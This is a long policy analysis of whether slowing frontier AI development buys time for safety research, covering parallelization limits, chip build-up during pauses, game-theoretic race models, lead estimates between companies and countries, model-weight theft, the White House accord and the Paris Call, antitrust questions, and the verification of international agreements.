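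Some readers of Soares's note doubted that the slow pieces were so important. One pointed out that the examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up a great deal when more people join, as it does in wartime. Soares's picture fits if safety requires a new theory, but much less well if it requires better versions of existing safeguards. Another reader asked whether building AGI also has steps that must happen in order. If it does, those steps give safety researchers more time.

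In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) thinks adding researchers can speed up progress only so much. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, several times over. AI research has similar limits. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes time. A million AI researchers also help only if they can avoid repeating one another's work. Better coordination tools would raise the limit, but somebody has to develop them first.

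Automated research in both safety and capability could therefore be slower than the number of researchers suggests. The deciding factor is which field has the longer chain of unavoidable steps. Nobody knows that either, although people who expect alignment to need new theory have reason to think it is safety.

Informal guesses about the value of time differ widely. One reader of Soares's note guessed that it would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future to double the time between people understanding roughly how AGI will work and strong superintelligence arriving. In Gan's scenario, adding 12 months to an 18-month takeoff lowers the risk of catastrophe by 35 percentage points. The two periods differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap between the estimates.

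### Chips that pile up during a pause

Chip factories keep running during a research pause. If companies keep buying chips, they can make progress faster when the pause ends, so some of the delay disappears. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by only about five months. By the same formula, a one-month pause delays it by about 11 days.

The AI Futures Project worries that chips left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. People would then have gained a year while the danger was low but had less time later, when they needed it most.

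In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing during it. The early AI model is fairly safe, and extra chips later let the company move more quickly through the stages with dangerous models. But this result assumes that taking a step twice as fast doesn't make it riskier. That is hard to believe, since a company in a hurry has less time to test each model before training the next. If rushed steps are more dangerous, the extra chips could raise the risk instead.

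Limits that continue after the pause would help. Under learn-then-replay, the company ends up with four times the computing power but uses only an eighth of it for capability research. Somebody would have to enforce that limit just when the extra computing power gave the company the most reason to break it. Governments could also limit the number of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests how much this might help. If growth in computing power slowed in line with OpenAI's own spending forecasts, and AI didn't start improving itself through better software alone, AI that succeeds at month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

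*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why more chips also make an agreement between countries harder to keep. Suppose two countries pause while one is six months behind. At first, the country behind would need a year of secret work to catch up. After two years of buying chips, it would need less than six months, leaving the leader much less time to find out and respond. Closer monitoring could make up for this, but it costs more, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If both countries also carry out safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32. All three periods are shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, but an agreement that let both sides keep adding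 chips would clearly weaken over time.

### Research that advances safety and capability together

Much safety research also makes AI more useful. For example, a better way for people to supervise an AI on hard tasks may also be a better way to train it. Researchers sometimes defend such work by saying that it helps alignment more than capability. Soares rejects this defence because the work usually speeds up the part of alignment that many people can do at once, and uses up time needed for the part that must be done in sequence.

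Whether Soares is right about a particular project again depends on how much hazard a month of safety work removes. Suppose a project removes 5% of all later hazard but brings AGI one month closer. The project does more harm than good if a month of ordinary safety work would have removed 8%, but it is well worth doing if a month would have removed only 1%. People who think extra time adds little safety should therefore be more willing to accept such research.

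Rules are also harder to write when safety work advances capability. In the paper on computing power, Gan tests fixed rules against 13 possible versions of safety research. When safety work doesn't advance capability, choosing a rule without knowing which version is true raises the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points. When it does, the wrong choice can raise the risk by nearly six points. In that case, customers get better AI models sooner, so a regulator who knew this could have asked them to give up more computing power for safety.

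Because safety and capability research are so hard to tell apart, Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish all the code and results from the computing power they reserve for safety, with a few exceptions, rather than asking auditors to separate the two. A company would gain little by using that computing power for secret capability work, since its competitors could read the results. But the whole field might then advance faster, which Soares fears.

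### How to measure the rate

Researchers could measure how quickly safety methods improve, though nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly. They would first record what share of models with planted faults get past the best available checks. A separate team that hasn't seen those faults would then spend six months developing better checks and test them on models with new faults. If the six months of work halved the share that got past, from 20% to 10%, the researchers would need about 200 faulty models in each test to have a good chance of detecting the change.

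They would then have to test the improved checks on a more capable model without adjusting them. If the old checks missed 20% of that model's faults and the new ones missed 15%, only half the improvement would have carried over. The share that carries over matters as much as the first number, because Gan's best plan fails if too much early knowledge is lost.

Repeating the experiment with different numbers of researchers would show how much of the work has to happen in order. For capability research, Trammell similarly proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem to see when extra agents stop helping. If a hundred times as many agents sped up capability research by a factor of 20 and safety research by a factor of three, automation would make the shortage of time worse.

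Planted faults are probably easier to find than the ones that matter, so bad results would be more convincing than good ones. If six months of work barely improved the checks, a regulator could hardly count on a year or two of delay to make superintelligence safe.

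## Whether competition leaves time to get it right

Even if another year of research would make AI much safer, a developer with rivals may not be willing to take the year. A company that skips a safety step keeps the whole benefit of being faster, while everyone shares the extra risk. If its rivals do the same, none of them gets ahead, and they all take more risk than any of them would have taken without competition.

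Several groups have built mathematical models of this problem. They disagree about how bad it is, mostly because they make different assumptions about what rivals do if one developer waits.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

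Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all of them choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. It would have won with probability 1/n, so this costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

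s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra competitors raise the danger because a team's carelessness hurts it only when it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. The gain from going faster stays the same.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2. At that value, the most capable team can take every precaution and still beat a reckless team with less than half its capability.

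| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The chance of disaster rises from left to right because teams that know more can adjust to their position. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its safety just far enough to stop the second team from overtaking it. Its safety level is then s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of disaster, and a leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

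Both effects have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, the danger falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When enmity is low and recklessness counts for more than skill, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

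These results depend on each team choosing its level of safety once, with no chance to respond to the others afterwards. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. If a company can't sell an AI it can't align, as Aschenbrenner suggested, some safety work would raise its score.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has negative expected value even for the firm that reaches it, yet all the firms keep racing.

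Suppose, for example, that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival. Each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and building AGI costs 1.

| Outcome | Expected value to the firm |
|---|---|
| It builds AGI first | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13 |
| Its rival builds AGI first | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |

If the firm expects its rival to build AGI, it races, because −13 from racing is better than −20 from not racing. Dziuda gives the same reason in a UChicago Harris article (2026), arguing that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

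The critical number also affects which policies work. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry of two or three companies, at least if it took resources away from safety as well as speed. This result assumes that firms care mainly about being first and that a catastrophe would hurt the losers as much as the winner.

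Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds time to the problem. The chance that AGI is safe after τ years of research is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. Waiting therefore always makes AGI safer, but in Tan's model competitors still don't wait. If S is the loser's share of the prize V, D the cost of a catastrophe and I the cost of building, the two sides can expect

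winner: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

loser: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The term for catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. If S is zero, a developer moves first whenever V is above I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. It expects to gain from moving first only if V is above (I + (1 − π) × D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

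In the example, that region runs from 1.25 to 26.25. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe extends it to 51.25 without making anyone more cautious. If each year of research halves the remaining risk, then after two more years AGI would be 95% likely to be safe, and building it would be worth +3.5 to the winner instead of −13. Both firms would be better off waiting, but a firm that expects its rival to launch tomorrow can't get those two years by holding back.

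Concern about safety can make this worse. If the firm thinks its rival's AGI would be only 70% likely to be safe, its expected payoff from losing is −30, so its advantage from moving first grows from 7 to 17. If each firm believes it is the careful one, both have more reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap", and it is a problem for anyone who wants to be first in order to make AI safe.

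Tan's conclusion is too strong as a general claim about racing, because it compares winning only with losing. In the last row of the table, nobody builds and the firm gets 0. A firm that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too. The risk of catastrophe is irrelevant to the decision only if the rival is about to launch regardless, which Tan assumes because the race is already under way. The model describes the last step of a race in which trust has broken down, but doesn't show that trust has to break down.

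### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that can speed up, slow down or stop development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. AI capability poses no danger while it stays behind safety research, and the danger grows as it pulls further ahead. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so a leader may stop out of self-interest alone until safety catches up.

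Both firms race if the danger is small. If it is large, racing can't last, because a firm does better by holding back. In between, the firms may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other, and an agreement could determine which they do. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but at some levels of danger the firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

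Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge increases the danger, but the teams in their model can respond to what they learn only by choosing how reckless to be. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep slowing down for as long as they see their rival doing the same. Companies that only watch each other's benchmark scores are closer to Armstrong and colleagues' teams, while companies with a working agreement would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

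In practice, whether competition leaves time to get AI safety right depends on how dangerous the competitors believe AI to be. Smith argued in September that people who want a slowdown also need to make China "properly scared". By then, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), both countries were expressing concern.

One careful company can slow the others a little. In the Chicago model, competitors respond to a convincing commitment to caution by slowing down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this would help, using the AI Futures Project's guess that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk. If one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three to the same low level, takeoff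 would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall to about 6%. The lone company therefore achieves about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the rule would.

A company that delays alone gives up its chance of winning, while companies that delay under a common rule keep theirs. In Gan's model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as companies under a common rule would require. The figure of 33 comes from the model's assumptions rather than from measurement. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, and with a starting risk of 25% the multiple falls to about seven.

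### How long the leads are

American AI companies have only short leads over one another. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that the companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The lead over China is harder to measure. The most common substitute is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months on its capabilities index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap in hacking and other cyber skills at six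 to seven months. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that some analysts in July thought an earlier Kimi model could narrow the American lead to "weeks".

These figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Still, none of the estimates is close to the two years that Aschenbrenner thought would leave room for caution, and three months is not much longer than the two months he thought would leave no room. Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days to cause a delay of two to five months. If only American companies adopted it, that delay could use up their whole lead.

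### Whether China would slow down too

That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed. Lifland and colleagues expect them to slow down because the American models they could steal or distill would be weaker. Distilling means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Gan's paper on international agreements includes this effect. In the paper, a country six months behind takes a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries at first and has less left to copy as it gets closer. But the year is another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, and Gan derived the 81% from it. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

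The claim is plausible, because copying is usually easier than inventing. But it supports a slowdown of months better than one of years, because a follower that catches up has to rely on its own research and can then pull ahead. In Gan's model, measures that slow the leader mainly late in takeoff reduce the risk from the leader's AI but raise the total risk, because the follower catches up just when AI is most dangerous. Reserving computing power for customers and safety again works better, because it spreads out the delay.

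### What theft would do

A trained model is a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so a theft could wipe out a 93-day lead in an afternoon. The thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale and the knowledge to build the next one, but a stolen model that was good at AI research could help supply that knowledge.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose lead falls to zero takes no precautions. Real companies might not go that far, but theft of the leader's AI model would remove the main reason to think they could slow down without being overtaken. Theft would also weaken an agreement between countries, because if both had the same AI model, either could break the agreement and move ahead without first catching up.

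Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Lifland estimates that the delay set progress back by only two or three days. If Anthropic would lose a three-month lead to a theft, lowering the chance of theft by about three percentage points would make up for the delay. Security is therefore one of the few kinds of caution that even a company determined to win should want.

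### What companies and governments have agreed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the main American agreement. As Gan describes it, each of the six companies promises four layers of protection: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would have their safety teams and auditors in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

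The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan calculates what might happen if the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5% to 25%. The risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because safer development would also encourage the companies to race faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. The contrast depends on Gan's guesses, but even without them, a company that passes every audit still has as much to gain from finishing first.

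The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security covers more countries but requires less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web reported that it commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

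An agreement to slow down might also be illegal, because competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whose views the US Chamber of Commerce published in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

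David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to that approach as well. Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because audits and waiting periods burden new companies more than established ones. But companies may also ask for regulation because, as in the Chicago model, common rules let them be careful without falling behind. Both motives could be present, and the details of a law would help to distinguish them. For example, a licence that every start-up had to buy would protect the largest companies, while a limit on the computing power they use for capability research would restrict them the most.

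Investors make it harder for companies to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. The companies have to earn that money back. This is a stronger argument against stopping than against a cap like Larsen and Dean's, which would let companies keep selling.

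### Checking that nobody cheats

A binding slowdown needs a way to catch a company or country that secretly goes faster, and enough time to respond. Within one country, auditors could talk to staff and check the kind of logs Larsen and Dean propose. They would also have to examine unreleased models, because a hidden lead would appear there.

Inspections between countries would start with hardware. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities. A 1987 agreement set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites. But checking training runs could expose secrets to a rival, the problem Carlsmith raises, whereas inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build better ones. Gan notes that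 this kind of exposure is one reason arms control is rare.

An agreement can deter cheating only if

time to detect + time to respond < time for cheating to pay off.

Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret project. If the project needs 12 months to catch up, they have a 93% chance of finding it in time. If it needs six, they have a 74% chance. Neither figure allows time for governments to argue about the evidence and act. Because the catch-up time shrinks as both countries buy chips, inspections that were good enough at first would have to improve. Gan finds that an agreement is worthwhile only if the necessary monitoring costs each country less than that country gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost twice as much as he assumes, the agreement in his example would fail from the start.

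Tan expects verification to work best early in the race, when a leader that can see its rival is years away has no reason to rush. Near the end, verification could instead cause a rush, because a country that sees its rival about to win may launch whatever it has. To prevent this, Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the prize. In the example with an 80% chance of safety, that share would have to be about 49%. It is hard to imagine either government offering that much, or believing the other's offer.

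### What would show that a slowdown can bind

Auditors are due to start work under the accord around the new year. If they can see how companies use their computing power, including for unreleased models, they could later enforce a limit on the speed of AI development. If they see only policies and summaries, enforcing a limit would first require building a monitoring system from scratch.

Another test is how competitors respond to Anthropic's promised 14-day wait. A common rule would look much more achievable if OpenAI and Google adopted similar waits and let outsiders check them. It would look less achievable if they used the time to overtake Anthropic, or if Anthropic dropped the promise once it fell behind. If a court treated public calls for a slowdown as an illegal agreement, legislation would be the only realistic way to get a common rule.

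The United States and China could test verification before either gives anything up. Each could declare a few data centres, run some forbidden training jobs there, and see whether the other's inspectors found them. They could also test whether the inspectors could find an undeclared data centre. If inspectors usually found such projects within a month or two, an agreement could survive even with leads as short as today's, but it probably couldn't if most projects stayed hidden for six months.

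The claim that China would slow down too can also be tested if American companies hold back for several months. If Chinese models then improve more slowly as they get closer to American ones, the United States can slow down for longer than its lead alone would allow. If Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, a slowdown by American companies alone could last only about as long as their lead.
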